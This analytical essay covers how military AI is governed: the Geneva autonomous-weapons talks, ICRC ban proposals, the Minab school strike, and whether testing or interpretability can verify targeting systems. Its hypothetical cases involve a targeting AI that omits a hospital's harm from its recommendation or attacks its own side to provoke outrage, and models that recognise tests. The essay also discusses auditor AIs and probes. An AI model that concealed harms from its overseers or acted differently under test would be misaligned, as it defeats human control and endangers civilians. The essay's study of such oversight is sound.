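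According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Because it refers to "major" military actions, it could leave out most of the contests in which machines already react to machines, such as an interceptor chasing a drone or a program blocking an intrusion. It also wouldn't prevent two AI advisers from pushing each other's commanders towards war, since a person would still approve each step.

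Even this much cooperation requires each government to decide whether making both sides' systems safer is worth possibly losing its own advantage. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times.

### Two more years in Geneva

The widest talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. A review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 agreed to develop an international instrument on these weapons within two years. A group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

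That is less than many had asked for. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The Red Cross afterwards regretted the lack of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

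The new mandate goes a little further than the last one. From 2024 to 2026, the experts were supposed to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in SIPRI's yearbook). Now they are to develop the instrument itself, but its legal force remains undecided. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can delay everyone else.

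Even a binding instrument might not cover machines that fight machines. China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted that the talks concern "lethal" autonomous weapons, while most states want to drop that word. An interceptor that destroys only uncrewed drones kills nobody when it works as intended, so a strict reading of that word could exclude it. In 2025 the negotiators considered clarifying that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded, and Bruun and colleagues report that this had wide support.

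The draft text that the experts worked from has five parts, which cover how to characterise the weapons, how the law of war applies, what to prohibit or regulate, other measures for complying with the law, and who is responsible. None of the headings is about how opposing weapons affect each other. A test requirement could still help indirectly, but in September negotiators had already removed a provision on predictable and safe functioning.

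States that lose patience could take the matter elsewhere, such as to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus to act. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in one of its committees to negotiate an instrument. Bruun and colleagues also mention the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the UN, and neither of which the United States, Russia or China has joined.

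## Is measuring behaviour enough, or must decisions be understood?

Governments that regulate AI systems used in conflict have to decide what evidence to accept before one enters service. The obvious evidence is good test results. Some researchers also want an explanation of how the system reaches its decisions, and the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can predict. Most of this debate concerns one machine and the people who oversee it, so it is less clear what each view implies when two machines fight each other.

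### Maoz and the hidden hospital

Uri Maoz, a neuroscientist at Chapman University in California who studies human intentions, argues that people do not control an AI system if they can't tell what it intends before it acts, even if it waits for their approval (Maoz, 2026, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata sull'IA è un'illusione*, the Italian edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review).

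Maoz's main example is a strike on a munitions store. In the version that Swissinfo's *IA* summarises from an interview, an AI system recommends the strike and gives it a 92% chance of success, so the person in charge approves it. The system doesn't mention that the explosion will also damage a nearby children's hospital and delay the rescue services. There is a human in the loop, but that person approves the strike without weighing this harm.

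The system could have left the hospital out for either of two reasons. Perhaps its designers never included harm to civilians in its score, so damage to the hospital didn't affect it. Or perhaps the damage helped the plan, because rescuers busy at the hospital can't save the store, and the 92% includes that effect. Maoz also imagines a system ordered to do the enemy as much harm as possible. It fires from enemy territory on a school bus in its own country to provoke outrage. That plan meets the goal as written, but people would call it a war crime.

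Maoz proposes to combine the neuroscience of intention with mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's components to find out what they do. Under this proposal, "auditor" AIs would watch other systems, and developers would have to test what a system intends before anyone used it. The threat probes on language models are an early tool of this kind.

### The case for measuring

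A critic who answered Maoz online in May 2026 supports mechanistic interpretability but objects to talk of intentions. The critic argues that a targeting model is a statistical system, so looking for its intentions may be a category error, like asking what a thermostat wants. On this view, researchers can examine a network's inner workings as a programmer debugs software, without assuming that it has a mind, and should measure its behaviour in the meantime.

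The critic would divide a targeting system into small models and test each separately. One might estimate harm to civilians, another check whether the intelligence is out of date, and a third compare the strike with the rules of engagement. Testers would try to make each model fail and publish its error rates. A model would enter service only if it made fewer mistakes than the people who do the job now, since their mistakes also kill civilians at a rate that armies could measure.

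The dispute over the word "intention" matters less than it seems. In the interview, Maoz says that a robot vacuum cleaner does not "want" to go into the kitchen, because it wants nothing. Maoz's argument only needs a way to find out which results a system is steering towards, and testers can sometimes learn that from behaviour. They could move the hospital five kilometres away on the system's map and ask again for the predicted chance of success. If it drops from 92% to 80%, damage to the hospital was part of the plan. If it stays at 92%, the system was ignoring the hospital, and its designers need to add civilian harm to the score.

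But the testers have to think of the hospital. A method that listed every factor that contributed to the 92% would mean they didn't have to guess, which is probably the best argument for Maoz's programme. Moving things on the map also works less well with language models that can recognise a test.

### What went wrong at Minab

The critic's main evidence is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The critic blames outdated data, not hidden machine goals, and thinks a program that checked how old the intelligence was would probably have caught the mistake.

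News reports mostly support this. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as one, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting on an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. At least one analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The two Tomahawk missiles killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on the same investigation. Counts of the total death toll range from more than 150 to at least 168.

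The critic treats it as settled that an AI model helped select the school, but the reports are less definite. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and ranks possible targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on it too heavily. None of this establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself.

The reports also suggest a weakness in the plan to test each part separately. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, while Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Every part could have passed its own test and still let the error through, because each group assumed that catching it was someone else's job. Testers would have to run the whole chain, for instance by planting 50 outdated records among 1,000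 and counting how many reach the final target list. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence, which is close to the check the critic wanted.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Since people must judge whether an attack is lawful, the ICRC concludes that commanders have to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and time in which it is active, whoever or whatever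 triggers the strike.

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia shows how demanding this is. Its target profile included propane tanks, so the commander would have had to vouch for every tank its camera might see. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. The drone's rule was fairly easy to understand, but it was still no basis for a lawful attack.

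The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". For all others, it wants limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off, and armies could use them only where there are no civilians.

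The ICRC's 2021 recommendation, *Autonomous weapons*, defined unpredictable weapons by their effects. The addition of "functioning" brings the definition closer to Maoz's position, because a weapon with an excellent test record might still fail the new standard if nobody could explain how it works. What the standard rules out depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. An undated ICRC statement says the ban would cover weapons that learn targets during use, and perhaps all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. The broader reading could rule out a fully autonomous interceptor that recognises drones with a neural network, even one that operates over empty fields.

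Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC agrees that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons, but wants a treaty so that developers and users know where the limits are.

### Can people decide at machine speed?

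Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026). Some military scholars doubt that human control can survive a fast war. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argued this in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an article in the college's online journal War Room (2024).

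The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide unwrapped ones in their mouths, hats and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras expect officers with too many decisions to cope in similar ways, by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper checks, or changing the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The machine would then be in control, although a person would still formally approve everything.

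Hill and Gerras cite Israeli officers who used Lavender, a system that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. One spent about 20 seconds on each target, and another spoke of 36,000 more waiting. Reviewing 36,000 targets would take one person 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours, almost three years of full-time work, at ten minutes each. Approving targets in batches also saves time, but it hides mistakes. Lavender was reportedly wrong as much as 10% of the time (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). If errors occur independently at that rate, an officer who approves 20 targets at once has an 88% chance of approving at least one wrong target (1 − 0.9²⁰).

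Soldiers who work with these systems describe them differently. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by the US Army officer Matthew Fecteau, argues that targeting remains a human command process. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and under Army doctrine the commander has the final say. Fecteau thinks flawed intelligence, not AI, probably caused the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in Iran, likewise said that humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot. In the same statement, quoted in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, he said that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds.

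This doesn't refute Hill and Gerras, who predict that the approvals will continue while the scrutiny behind them shrinks. Fecteau nearly concedes this, warning that operators may increasingly check a model's logic instead of challenging it. At Minab, people reviewed and approved the target. Keating describes another case from the same war, which CNN reported in September. US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst, working with AI, had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake.

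But neither of these was a fight at machine speed, since a school doesn't move and a ship moves slowly. Officials told Bloomberg that there was less time to finalise targets before Minab because the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People chose that pace and could have chosen a slower one, but nobody can do that in the five seconds of an interception. Hill and Gerras are right about such fights, where the only human decisions that count are made beforehand, such as where the machine may operate and how many shots it may fire.

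### Two batteries on one border

Suppose two hostile states each put an automated battery on its side of a border. Each battery fires at drones that come close and at any launcher that fires on it, and each has done well in its own side's tests.

The critic would compare the battery with human crews. If crews wrongly fire on 2% of harmless aircraft and the battery on 1%, the battery is better for ordinary traffic. But the enemy's software affects what the battery meets. If that software finds a decoy that always draws fire, the 1% no longer applies, just as the Go program's superhuman record did not protect it from an opponent trained to beat it. Every battery with the same software would fire on the same decoy, while human crews differ from each other and can warn each other.

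The scorecard also has to measure more than errors. Shooting back at a launcher is not an error, so an exchange could grow out of control with no errors on either side. A better benchmark would include the battery's multiplier from the gain model, measured at many levels of fire.

Understanding how a battery makes decisions could help predict what it will do in situations that tests haven't covered. If engineers discovered that it fires on anything approaching faster than 60 metres per second, they could predict that it would shoot at a medical helicopter approaching at 70, even if no helicopter had appeared in a test. Likewise, anyone who read both Amazon sellers' pricing rules could have foreseen the runaway price.

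But neural networks rarely contain a rule that simple, and readings of their activations can also become less reliable in new situations, as the collusion probes did. So it is an open question whether internal readings predict behaviour against a new opponent better than test scores do. Researchers could test this by giving one team a policy's test results and another team its probe readings, then asking both to predict how the policy will do against an opponent neither team has seen.

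Both batteries, however, would probably pass a test of intentions, because neither has escalation as a goal and the escalation comes from how they act on each other.

The critic and the Red Cross also disagree about what a commander needs to know to be responsible for a weapon. The critic argues that a naval officer who launches a Tomahawk has never needed to understand its guidance algorithm, only what the missile can do, how it fails and which rules apply. The aftermath of Minab gives this view some support. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and that finding concerns the attack, not how Maven works.

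The comparison is weaker for the border battery, because people choose a Tomahawk's target, while the enemy's moves trigger the battery. With a 1% error rate, its commander can expect about ten wrong shots for every 1,000 harmless aircraft, but can't say which aircraft those will be. The ICRC would not accept that, because it wants every possible strike judged beforehand. A commander could still meet much of this demand by setting tight limits, even without fully understanding the network. A battery that may fire only over an empty strip of land, for two hours and at most 20 times, can do little that its commander doesn't expect. The ICRC proposes limits like these to protect people, but a cap on shots also ends the feedback loop.

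Limits also make it clearer whom to hold responsible. If an exchange escalates while both batteries stay within their published error rates, each government can say that its machine worked as certified. A government can less easily excuse a missing cap that way, since some official had to decide to leave it out.

The ICRC's paper leaves out weapons whose autonomy is limited to functions such as locking on to a target that a person has already chosen, so it probably doesn't cover the Ukrainian interceptors whose operators select a drone on a screen. It also leaves out AI systems that only advise commanders. Maoz's proposal is more useful for these systems than for the batteries, because an AI adviser can plan several moves ahead. Before accepting a recommendation, a government could inspect its own adviser, though not its rival's, to see what the plan assumes about how the rival will respond.
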